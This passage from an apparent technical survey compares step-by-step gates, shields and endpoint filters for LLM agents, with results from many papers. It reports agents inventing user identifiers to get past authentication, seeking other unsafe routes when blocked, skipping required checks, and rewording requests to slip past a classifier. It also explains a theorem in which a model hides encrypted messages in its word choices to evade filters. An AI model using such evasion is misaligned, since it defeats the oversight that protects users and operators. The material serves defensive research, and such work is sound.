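To find such points, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the run as a game between the program and its environment. They combine an automaton for the rule with a model of how the environment can behave. They then compute the *winning region* W, the set of states from which the program can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all states that don't already break the rule. It repeatedly removes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the program no action leading to a remaining state. When there is nothing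 more to remove, the remaining states are W. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

A shield intervenes earlier than a monitor that waits for a bad prefix. A prefix is bad only if *no* continuation obeys the rule, whereas a shield acts as soon as the program could no longer *guarantee* that the rule will be obeyed. It keeps the valve shut at 94 litres even if someone is running a bath. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines minimal interference as disabling an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

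*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only within the assumed model. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the environment might do. If the environment does something else, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won by the shield, which guarantees nothing from then on. Such a model is easy to build for a water tank but hard to build for an agent that exchanges emails with strangers. If the model allowed for every possible reply, the shield would probably block almost everything, and a narrower model would miss some replies.

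Even a correct shield can leave an agent with no way to finish its task. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a deterministic planner that ignored the rules, so that enforcement was the only difference between runs. In 79 episodes, the rules permitted no route to the goal, so a correct shield had to let the mission fail. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

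### What prevention requires in an agent

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, asks when guarantees like these also apply to agents that use tools and delegate tasks. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, places adapters at the points where an agent calls a tool or contacts another agent. Some adapters only report events, while others hold an operation until the monitors return their verdicts. Each monitor receives its own selection of the data.

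That selection has to contain enough for the monitor to answer its question. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives of a history τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer, such as whether τ is a bad prefix. The view is sufficient if, for all possible histories τ and τ′,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor using only this view exists if and only if the condition holds. Suppose the refund agent serves two customers, Ana and Ben, and the monitor's log omits their names. After the agent checks Ana's identity, the log looks the same whether it refunds Ana or Ben. The monitor could block every refund it can't verify, but that would also block Ana's legitimate refund.

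Ferrando tested this with eight scripted requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. Each report needed approval for its own incident. With the full view, the monitors blocked exactly the six unsafe requests. Without the incident labels, one unsafe report went out because an approval for another incident seemed to cover it. When the monitors received only the external tool's events, without the local approvals, they also blocked the two legitimate reports. Omitting events can also make an old approval look recent if, for example, approvals expire after six observed events.

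Ferrando also distinguishes a rejected attempt from a completed effect. Suppose the agent requests a refund too early, the gate blocks the request, and the agent then checks the customer's identity and asks again. The second request is fine, but a monitor for "the agent never *requests* a refund before an identity check" has already returned "violated", and that verdict is final. A system that blocks refunds whenever the verdict is "violated" will block all later refunds in the run.

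The gate should compare the current request with what has actually happened, while a separate monitor records the attempts. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would not replace this separation, because the reset could erase the record of an identity check or a withdrawn approval. In a scripted test with 34 tool requests, two monitors using different information together blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones, including safe requests that came after a refusal. Either monitor alone let two unsafe requests through.

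Ferrando then states when a gate prevents every unsafe effect. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the proposed effect, and L the set of acceptable sequences. L contains the empty sequence, and every prefix of a sequence in L is also in L. The completed effects always stay in L if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the system can hold it.
2. The system decides on effects and carries them out one at a time, so that the gate checks the true u.
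3. A mandatory gate rejects every x for which ux is not in L, and the system waits for its verdict.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, actually stops the effect.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence is in L. A blocked effect leaves u unchanged, and an allowed effect extends u to a sequence still in L. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's intentions or competence, so if an unsafe effect occurs, one of the four conditions has failed.

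The first condition fails if a refund agent can also run scripts and one of them contacts the payment provider directly, bypassing the monitor. Li and colleagues note that *VIGIL* can't detect what happens inside a script unless it appears as a tool call. Schneider raised the same problem for ordinary programs, where forbidding messages requires first identifying every way to send one.

Suppose the shop has paid out €9,000 of its €10,000 daily limit, and two copies of the agent, working in parallel, each propose an €800 refund. If the gate checks both proposals against the €9,000 total, it approves both, and the total reaches €10,600. To prevent this, the system has to check and release each refund as one indivisible operation, because keeping the log in the right order isn't enough.

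A monitor may accept an action that it should reject. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models invent user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and look for other unsafe routes when a monitor blocks the direct one. Even where enforcement stops up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, agents complete fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Ferrando's monitors accept only a completed approval as evidence, never the agent's claim to have one. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor's records, or it could add an identity check that never happened.

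If the gate relies on a classifier, an agent can also get past it by trying repeatedly. Misses add up over repeated attempts, just as false alarms add up over repeated checks. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one bad proposal gets through is about 64% by Ray's formula. Repeated attempts at the same action may not be fully independent, but an agent that rewords its request each time gives the classifier new chances to err.

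An adapter that detects a refund only after the agent has sent it can raise an alarm but can't stop the payment. If the monitor times out, a system that "fails open" pays the refund without a verdict, which breaks the fourth condition. A system that "fails closed" meets the condition by holding the refund, but then even customers who have passed their identity check have to wait for their money until the monitor is running again.

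## The case for checking the finished output

A gate must approve or block a refund based only on the earlier steps. An endpoint filter is applied once, after the run ends. An agent's actions may already have taken effect by then, but whoever judges the run is in a much better position to do so.

### What the judge gains by waiting

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to recognise a phishing email, and the answer opens with a full example of one. The first 150 tokens look like a convincing phishing email, but by token 400 the answer includes a line-by-line explanation of the tricks. A filter that reads the whole answer can use that explanation to distinguish the lesson from an actual phishing email.

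The filter can also check for omissions, such as a missing warning about side effects from the medical chatbot, because every precise requirement on a trace is either met or not met once the trace is complete. Many useful tests make little sense before then. Half a program usually won't run, so its test suite is only useful once the program is finished. A summary that must mention every deadline in a contract fails only if it ends with a deadline missing. To check rules about the steps themselves, the filter needs the whole trace, since an agent can break a rule along the way and still reach a correct final balance.

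A developer who checks only the finished output can use a slower and more expensive check than one who checks every step, such as a large model, several models or a person. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that an external verifier adds a second model's computation at each step. They also tested a signal that takes less computation, the probabilities that the generator had assigned to its own tokens. On mathematics problems, when each method wrongly flagged about 30% of correct solutions, the external verifier caught more than 90% of the incorrect ones and the token probabilities caught about half.

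The filter can also come from a different company than the generator, which makes the two less likely to share blind spots. When policies change, the developer can update the filter without changing the generator, as Ball and Haupt point out in *Don't Walk the Line* (2026).

Finally, an endpoint filter lets the model make mistakes and fix them. An agent repairing a program may break three tests before it gets all of them to pass, and a rule against breaking tests would end that run early. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) measured such a loss in *E-valuator*, a method that stops an agent when its steps seem to be heading for a wrong answer. On one dataset, the method kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The lost accuracy came from runs that would have succeeded if the method hadn't stopped them. When an endpoint filter rejects a result, the system can generate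 another, a method called rejection sampling.

### What repeated checks cost

If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and errors are independent, running 500 checks per response wrongly stops about 39% of harmless responses. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 responses a day, 100 of them harmful. A single check at the end wrongly stops about 100 harmless responses, while 500 checks per response wrongly stop about 39,000. Even if both methods catch every harmful response, about half of the single check's alarms are correct, compared with about one in 400 for the repeated checks. To bring the overall false-alarm rate back down to 0.1%, each of the 500 checks would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 500,000.

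The true total is lower because real errors are correlated. Most false alarms come from a few responses, such as a scene about poisons in a crime novel. If 500 checks produced a false alarm only as often as 10 independent checks would, the total would be about 1%. Developers can't calculate the total from the rate per check, so they have to measure it over whole runs.

Schirmer and colleagues therefore define the false-alarm risk as the probability that the safety score ever drops below the threshold during a run that is in fact safe. Sadhuka and colleagues give a procedure for keeping this risk below a chosen level α:

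1. Collect runs that are known to have ended well.
2. For each run, record the most suspicious score it reached at any step.
3. Set the threshold so that a share of at most α of such runs would exceed it, with a margin for chance.

Because step 2 takes the worst score of a whole run, the threshold already reflects the correlation between checks. For a false-alarm rate of α with confidence 1 − δ, the developer needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) good runs. That is 59 runs for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate at the same confidence.

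*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that help maintain machinery, had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. It missed that target when its thresholds were set on separate windows of sensor data, but every version stayed below 5% on both engine datasets when the thresholds were set on whole trajectories.

There is even a kind of score for which the number of checks doesn't matter. Let p₀ be the probability of the verifier's scores so far among runs that end badly, and p₁ their probability among runs that end well. The ratio

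M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t)

measures the evidence against the run after t steps. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that M_t ever reaches 1/α during a good run is at most α. A threshold of 1,000 thus keeps false alarms at or below 0.1%, whether there are 500 checks or 5 million. In practice p₀ and p₁ are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from data and still set the threshold with the procedure above.

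The 39% figure therefore applies to a developer who moves from one check to 500 and keeps the old threshold. A developer who adjusts the threshold to avoid those false alarms will miss more harmful responses. At the last token, a monitor and an endpoint filter that use the same classifier read the same text, but the monitor needs a stricter threshold because its earlier checks have already used up part of the allowance for false alarms. A harmful response that becomes recognisable only near its end is therefore more likely to get past the monitor. The advantage of the monitor is that it stops some bad runs early. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematics, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

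Monitors for agents still raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that in four pairings of a monitor with a dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were about safe runs. These percentages are shares of alarms, so they can't be compared with the 39% above, and they depend on how many runs were unsafe. But someone who investigates each alarm and finds no problem about half the time may soon stop looking closely.

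### Training the generator to suit its filter

A filter's mistakes also depend on which responses the generator produces. Developers often train a generator so that the filter rejects fewer of its responses. Ball and Haupt argue that this tends to produce responses just on the acceptable side of the filter's cutoff, where small errors in the score let harmful responses through and block harmless ones. Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the generator to produce responses that score away from the cutoff, on either side.

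They justify this with a short theorem. The filter gives each response a score t, where higher means more likely to be unsafe, and blocks it if t is at or above a cutoff τ. Let U₀(t) be the expected value of releasing a response with score t, and U₁(t) the expected value of blocking it. Assume that U₀ never rises as t increases, that U₁ never falls, and that the two are equal at τ. Then releasing a response below τ is worth at least U₀(τ), and blocking one above τ is worth at least U₁(τ), which is the same amount. The system's expected value is therefore lowest for responses at the cutoff.

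In training, the generator receives the reward

R = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

where u is another model's rating of how helpful response y is to prompt x, and 0.5 is the cutoff. A blatantly harmful response earns as much from the second term as a clearly harmless one, because the filter will catch it. This would be a reckless way to train a model that was going to run without a filter.

Ball and Haupt trained four open models on 7,880 prompts made up of ordinary requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, filtered the models' responses. GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered output, and blocked responses counted as harmless but unhelpful.

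| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 (not significant) |

Less harm got through even though the filter was the same before and after. A buyer can therefore learn fairly little about how a filter will perform behind a particular generator from an error rate that a vendor measured on other people's text.

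The method needs a capable filter and a capable generator. With a smaller filter, ShieldGemma-2B, harmfulness also fell, but helpfulness dropped by 0.89. When Ball and Haupt left out the helpfulness rating u, the three larger models still improved, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. They also rewarded the generator for more explicit harm on unsafe prompts, to make the harm easier for the filter to detect. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter still missed some of the explicit responses.

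Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training against a filter's score could also teach a generator to produce harmful text that the filter confidently accepts. GPT-4.1's ratings suggest that this didn't happen much here, though the training responses were at most 96 tokens long. Their main comparison is with the untrained models, so it doesn't show how Boundary Guidance compares with the usual training against rejection.

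### Making effects wait

A check on finished text can prevent harm if the system holds the response until the check is over. An agent's actions can do harm before a final check, and Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early solution in *GoEX*. At the time, people usually approved a model's code or actions before they ran. Patil and colleagues argued that predicting what code will do is hard, and that judging what it has done is often much easier. Their software lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to undo the result. If the agent deletes an email, for example, the software can keep a local copy. When an action can't be undone, the software limits what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give the agent access to a bank account.

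More recent systems borrow the *transaction* from databases, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent explores, executes and validates in cycles, and the effects of a cycle spread only after validation. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction:

1. The agent's changes to files go into a private copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real thing.
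2. Outgoing messages and requests go into an outbox.
3. The system records which earlier results each step has used.
4. When the task is ready to commit, the system checks all of this against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy.
5. If the check passes, the system applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is routine, and the summary may not contain the key in its original form. Only a record of where the data came from shows that the message draws on a secret.

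In another example, the agent runs a harmless-looking helper command that writes to a sensitive configuration file. A gate that checks only the command would probably allow it. *Cordon* runs the command on the private copy, finds the changed file and discards it.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that end in a policy violation if nothing intervenes. Defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14 of the violations, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. *Cordon* stopped all 45. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with it as without it. The workflows concentrate on violations that are hard to see in any single step, the kind *Cordon* is designed to stop. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter in an ordinary office.

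Some actions can't wait because the agent needs their results. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The agent needs real answers from the booking services, so *Atomix* makes the reservations at once and cancels them if the task fails. It holds back the email and tells the agent that it is queued.

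*Atomix* also compared ways to prevent emails from going out when the task behind them had failed or lost its purpose. Out of 500 such emails, a system that tries to compensate afterwards sent 400, and one that restores a saved state and tries again sent 200. The Atomix system sent none, as did two other methods that hold emails back. All the methods still sent the 500 other emails that should have gone out. But when the researchers gave Atomix the wrong label for the email tool, it sent 300 of the emails it should have stopped, so the developer has to know which of an agent's tools have effects that can't be undone.

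Holding effects back doesn't guarantee that they all happen together either. If a task ends with two emails and the second fails permanently after the first has gone out, half of the result has already been delivered. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no software above the level of the tools can prevent this.

### Effects that cannot be undone

An undo button offers less protection than it seems to. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its owner has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper's draft register of 536 tools that agents can call lists 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 that change anything. These labels are uncertain. One author reviewed 148 of them with help from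 an AI and agreed with only 75. He thought most of the other tools were harder to undo than their labels indicated.

Effects that nobody can fully undo include:

- **A disclosed secret.** Deleting the message doesn't make its readers forget what was in it.
- **An email, a bank transfer or a physical movement.** *Atomix* holds back all three for this reason. The recipient of a transfer may agree to return the money, but that is a new decision by someone else.
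- **A deletion without a saved copy.**
- **A lost place in a queue.** *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that was exploring a booking service and removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent replied that it couldn't restore the member's place.
- **A change that others have built on.** In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old version of a file also erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the two versions removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's edits when these were in a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, the system left the file as it was, which kept the colleague's edits but didn't undo the agent's change.

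Research on AI agents rarely addresses how to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found some way of rolling back changes in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered effects outside the system.

The agent can still delay most of these effects until an endpoint filter has checked the output. The difficult ones are those it can neither undo nor postpone, and they can look harmless. For example, opening a web page can send data to whoever runs the site, because the address itself can contain data, and the agent needs the page before it can continue. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents and examined 29 in which they could identify the action that served the attacker. A rule requiring approval for every change but not for reading would have paused 18 of them. Also requiring approval for web access once the agent has read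 data would have paused all 29, with only nine extra approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. For the 11 attacks that only the second rule would have paused, an endpoint filter would have been too late if the agent's web requests had already sent the data.

### When the filter can't tell

The other main objection is that even a filter with the whole output and plenty of time may be unable to recognise harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can happen. Informally, their theorem about output filters is:

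For every language model M with sufficiently random output, there are a model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that M′ produces outputs that are harmful under H′ but that no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M.

M′ takes about as long to run as M, and the filter may take much longer than either. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H′ when the model is in use. The theorem also assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A typical puzzle is to compute

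r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes p and q. Someone who knows p and q can reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square t times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

The construction hides a message in the choice of words:

1. A language model needs random bits to choose its tokens. Ball and colleagues devise a way to choose them so that someone who knows M can work back from the finished text to the bits.
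2. M′ replaces the random bits with a harmful message in encrypted form, together with a time-lock puzzle whose solution unlocks it. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle this looks like random bits, so the text looks like ordinary output from M.
3. H′ recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle and rates the text by the message inside. For ordinary output from M, it almost always agrees with the original measure of harm.

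If a filter could distinguish the two kinds of text, it could also distinguish the hidden string from random bits, which the puzzle is supposed to prevent.

This situation is artificial. Ball and colleagues themselves call the models in their related theorem about prompt filters contrived and deliberately pathological. The measure of harm in the theorem about outputs is also artificial, because solving the puzzle takes exponentially long and the text therefore counts as harmful for containing a message that no one could feasibly read. They note that a smaller t would also work, but the theorem then covers only filters that are much faster than whoever solves the puzzle. That version is closer to a real threat, such as a model that smuggles instructions past a filter that has one second to check them, to an accomplice who has a week to decode them.

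The theorem doesn't affect harm that is easy to recognise in the output, such as a violent picture or a refund issued without an identity check. Ball and colleagues are concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain groups of clients. They also point out that theoretical weaknesses have become practical before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical.

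The result gives little support for checking each step instead, because it also limits any monitor that only reads the text as it appears. The finished text contains everything such a monitor reads. If the monitor could distinguish M′ from M partway through, an endpoint filter could do the same by running the monitor on each prefix of the finished text and rejecting the text if any prefix was flagged. This filter would still be efficient, so the theorem rules it out.

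The theorem may not apply to a monitor with more access. If the overseer could see the model's probabilities for each token and drew the tokens with its own random bits, M′ could hide the message only by giving its chosen tokens a probability of nearly 1, which the overseer would notice. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have no access to the model's internals. Their theorem doesn't cover checks that read a model's activations, like the one for image generators that stops runs after pass 15, but it doesn't show that such checks would succeed either.

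## The case for constraining each step

An agent that asks its user before sending $100 leaves the same bank balance as one that sends the money without asking. A filter that checks only the balance can't distinguish them, and a filter that checks the whole trace can detect that the agent didn't ask only after the money is gone. Supporters of path constraints argue that because a rule like "ask before you pay" governs the order of steps, it should be applied when the agent proposes the payment.

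### What a check during the run makes possible

A second reason to check early is that some effects are irreversible. When an agent can neither undo an effect nor postpone it until a final check, only a gate before the step can prevent it.

A stricter approach leaves the agent no unsafe action to choose. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose permitted actions the developer lists in a configuration file. The software restricts the agent to this list before the agent acts, so unsafe operations are "excluded by construction rather than detected after the fact". In the paper's example, a code-review agent gets two GitHub tools, one for reading a proposed change and one for posting a comment. The agent could still write a bad review, but neither tool lets it merge the code. A shop's refund agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so the shop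 still has to decide when the agent may use it.

When a chatbot streams its answer, checking each chunk lets the user start reading much sooner. Suppose the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and the answer has 500 tokens. A filter that checks only the finished answer keeps the screen blank for ten seconds. A filter that scans chunks of 25 tokens can show the first words after about half a second, and the user still sees only text that has been scanned.

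Stopping a bad run early also saves computation, though often not much. The check on image generators that decides after 15 of 50 passes saves 70% of the work on each run it stops. If it stops one run in 100, it saves 0.7% of the total work, minus the computation the check itself uses. The saving is larger when more runs fail.

Finally, a gate can reject one step and keep the rest. Suppose an agent spends 30 steps investigating a complaint and then proposes to refund the wrong order. An endpoint filter would discard the whole run, while a gate would reject only the refund and let the agent propose another without repeating the investigation.

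The objection that false alarms add up over many checks is weaker here than in chat moderation. A classifier that estimates harm can err at every check, but a rule that compares a tool's name with a list gives the same answer every time. Errors then come from rules that are badly written or missing.

### Rules about the next action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer developers a small language for these rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example begins with a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob may be the user's son, who gets money regularly, but the agent might also pick a new colleague with the same name. The rule reads:

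```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is a transfer that the agent is about to make. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds if the recipient isn't a family member. The agent then pauses until the user approves or cancels the transfer. A transfer to the son goes through without approval.

Other rules can stop the run, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the model to reconsider. A change in the environment or the end of the task can also trigger a rule, so developers can write an endpoint filter in the same language.

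Most of the difficulty is in writing the condition. Somebody has to program `is_to_family_member`, and a version that compares first names would approve the mistake the rule is supposed to prevent.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in three settings. In the first, they gave an agent 750 instructions to write and run risky code, across 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of the flagged programs run because they looked harmless. About one flag in six was therefore unnecessary, and without a person to clear those flags, the rules would have blocked legitimate work.

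The second setting was a household robot given both harmless instructions and dangerous ones, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rules stopped it from carrying out any dangerous instructions in all ten categories, whereas without them it had carried out up to 79% in a category. Its success on harmless instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third setting consisted of eight driving scenarios in which the software had broken a traffic law or failed to complete its journey, and the rules brought it into compliance in all eight.

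Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while the code and household agents took about 25 and 10 seconds per run, respectively. Any delay for user approval depends on how quickly the user responds.

These results are good, but they come from rules that fit the danger. In the household cases, a single rule that allowed pouring only onto listed objects covered 96 of them. The researchers wrote the code rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the tests show little about dangers that nobody has described, such as a new way for a shop's agent to lose money.

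Language models can write the rules, with mixed success. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 some examples and asked it to write rules. Those rules stopped 87% of the risky code. On household tasks, about 96% of what the rules blocked was unsafe, but they caught only 71% of the unsafe cases. In driving, they worked in five of eight scenarios.

In one failure, the model turned a requirement not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results into a ban on all pouring, which would also prevent watering houseplants. A rule against deleting configuration files covered the files in the examples but missed similar ones. Another rule made a car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the following distance.

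### Rules that connect several steps

*VIGIL*, by Li and colleagues, deals with violations that no single action reveals. In one example, taken from a recorded run, an agent processed video from a car's camera to find moving objects. The instructions required the agent to estimate the camera's own motion and validate that estimate before computing the final result. The agent skipped the validation, but each action it took was permitted and the result passed every format check.

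To see how the system finds such a fault, suppose the refund agent has looked up Ana's order and checked her identity, and now proposes a refund for Ben.

1. The software turns each tool call into an event with a type, named arguments, a status and an output. Here the events are a lookup (customer: Ana), an identity check (customer: Ana) and a pending refund (customer: Ben).
2. A language model translates the written policy into one of a few standard forms. This policy has the form "A only after B", with the same customer in both places.
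3. The software expands the policy into a condition on each event e in the run:

   refund(e) ⇒ for some earlier event e′, check(e′) and customer(e′) = customer(e)

4. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the conditions with the recorded events. Neither earlier event is an identity check for Ben, so the record contradicts the condition on the refund.
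5. The software blocks the refund and reports which event caused the contradiction.

The language model plays no part in the verdict, so an agent can't pass steps 3 to 5 through persuasion. However, the verdict depends on a complete record, because the software treats any unrecorded event as if it didn't happen.

Li and colleagues compared four methods on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a policy and 80 did not.

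| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that judges the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which lists permitted tool calls | 40 | 47 |

The comparison favours VIGIL in two ways. The researchers kept a violation in the test set only if they could identify it from the trace. They also gave the AgentSpec rules no memory of earlier steps, but a developer could probably write a condition that searches for an earlier check, because Wang and colleagues define a condition as a function of the whole run so far. VIGIL barely beat the best rival on two other benchmarks, where a single action is usually enough to reveal the violation. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, it scored 94.2% against 94.1% on one benchmark and 96.3% against 96.0% on the other.

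Eight false alarms in 80 harmless runs is also a high rate for everyday use. If one run in 100 breaks a policy, 1,000 runs would include ten violations and 990 harmless runs. At the measured rates, the monitor would catch nearly all ten violations and raise about 99 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven would indicate a real violation.

Some of the false alarms came from the translation in step 2. One policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

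Errors of this kind may be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. Models usually get the syntax right, so a faulty translation runs without an error message and enforces the wrong rule. Describing a whole task in a planning language is harder than filling in a short form such as "A only after B", and VIGIL's results suggest that its short forms help. A shop would still be wise to read the translated rule before relying on it.

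VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. The translation took more than 90% of that time, and a developer can do it once and store the result. The solver took about a quarter of a second.

The same researchers examined 216 runs with published instruction packages from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. The monitor raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one run, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent issued commands even after its version check failed.

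Both sets of tests used recorded runs, so they measure detection, not whether an agent would have finished its task after a refusal. A refusal also doesn't undo earlier steps. An agent that has booked a flight and then can't pay for the hotel leaves its user with a flight but no hotel. Li and colleagues let the developer choose between stopping, asking the user and restoring the last saved state, though restoring a state can't unsend an email. Checking before the first lasting change helps. In the version example, blocking the first command leaves nothing half done, while the researchers warn that continuing with an outdated program can leave an installation partly applied.

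### Checking the workflow in advance

Some developers define an agent's possible routes in advance as a graph, with steps as nodes and permitted moves as arrows. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks such graphs before the agent runs. The software pairs each step in the graph with each state of a rule's automaton and searches for a pair that breaks the rule.

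Suppose the shop's graph leads from the lookup to the identity check and then to the refund, but a developer has added a shortcut from the lookup to the refund for small orders. The search follows the shortcut with the automaton still in the state "Unchecked", reaches the refund and prints the path. A monitor would detect the problem only when a customer with a small order requested a refund. The search covers every route in the graph, so it can raise false alarms about routes the agent would never take. If an agent may call any tool at any time, the graph has an arrow between every pair of steps, and nearly every rule about the sequence of steps would fail.

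The software extracts the graph from four common agent frameworks. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. Xavier and colleagues tried it on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, such as an email draft with no route to sending, and ten lacked a step for human approval. The researchers had built the workflows themselves to include typical mistakes, so these numbers don't indicate how common the mistakes are. They evaluated the rules on the graphs and on 180 randomly generated traces, so the results don't show how often a working agent would violate the rules or complete its tasks.

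They also wrote 15 policies for agents, on matters such as destructive commands, personal data and payments, and all 15 turned out to be safety properties. A gate can enforce only safety properties, so if most practical policies are of this kind, the limit hardly restricts developers.

One reason to be careful with this result is how Agentproof interprets "after a, eventually b". In ordinary logic this is a liveness property, which no unfinished run can violate, but Agentproof takes it to mean that b must happen before a happens *again*, which is a safety property. Five of the 15 policies have this form, and a sixth chains two such requirements together. One of the five requires a human to review each email draft. Under Agentproof's interpretation, an agent that drafts one email and sends it without review doesn't violate this policy, because it never writes a second draft.

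The other reasons concern the sample. Xavier and colleagues both designed the language and wrote the policies, and they acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose a requirement that didn't fit. They also chose policies so that every form in the language appeared at least once. They drew on some outside sources, including European data protection law and a security industry list of risks. But even if the 15 policies were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of real policies falling outside the class, since 0.82 to the power of 15 is about 0.05.

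Other evidence points the other way. Nearly half of the formulas that Bauer and colleagues took from real engineering projects could not be judged true or false at any point in an endless run. VIGIL's language includes obligations that the software can judge only when the run ends, so its designers evidently expected to need them. The earlier finding makes it plausible that prohibitions and preconditions cover much of what a company wants from an agent, but it doesn't establish what proportion.

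### Acting on a prediction

Checking only the next action against a rule may reveal a violation too late to prevent it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that puts water on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out doesn't break this rule, but once the ten minutes have passed, it is too late to prevent the violation. A shield, which blocks steps after which safety is no longer guaranteed, would need a model of everything that might delay the robot. ProbGuard instead estimates from experience how likely a delay is.

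It first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no answers: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The developer then records some runs and counts how often one state follows another. If state i occurred n_i times and state j came next n_ij times, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

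(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where k_i is the number of states that can follow i at all. Adding 1 to each count prevents the software from treating a possible move as impossible because it hasn't happened yet.

Each of 37 invented runs started with the robot in the kitchen and the stove on. The robot eventually turned the stove off in 35 runs and stayed away too long in the other two.

| From | To | Count | Estimated probability |
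|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove on | Stove off | 35 | 36/45 = 0.8 |
| In the kitchen, stove on | Away, stove on | 8 | 9/45 = 0.2 |
| Away, stove on | In the kitchen, stove on | 6 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Away, stove on | Away too long | 2 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

Let u be the chance of an eventual violation when the robot is in the kitchen, and v the chance when it is away. Then

u = 0.2v and v = 0.3 + 0.7u

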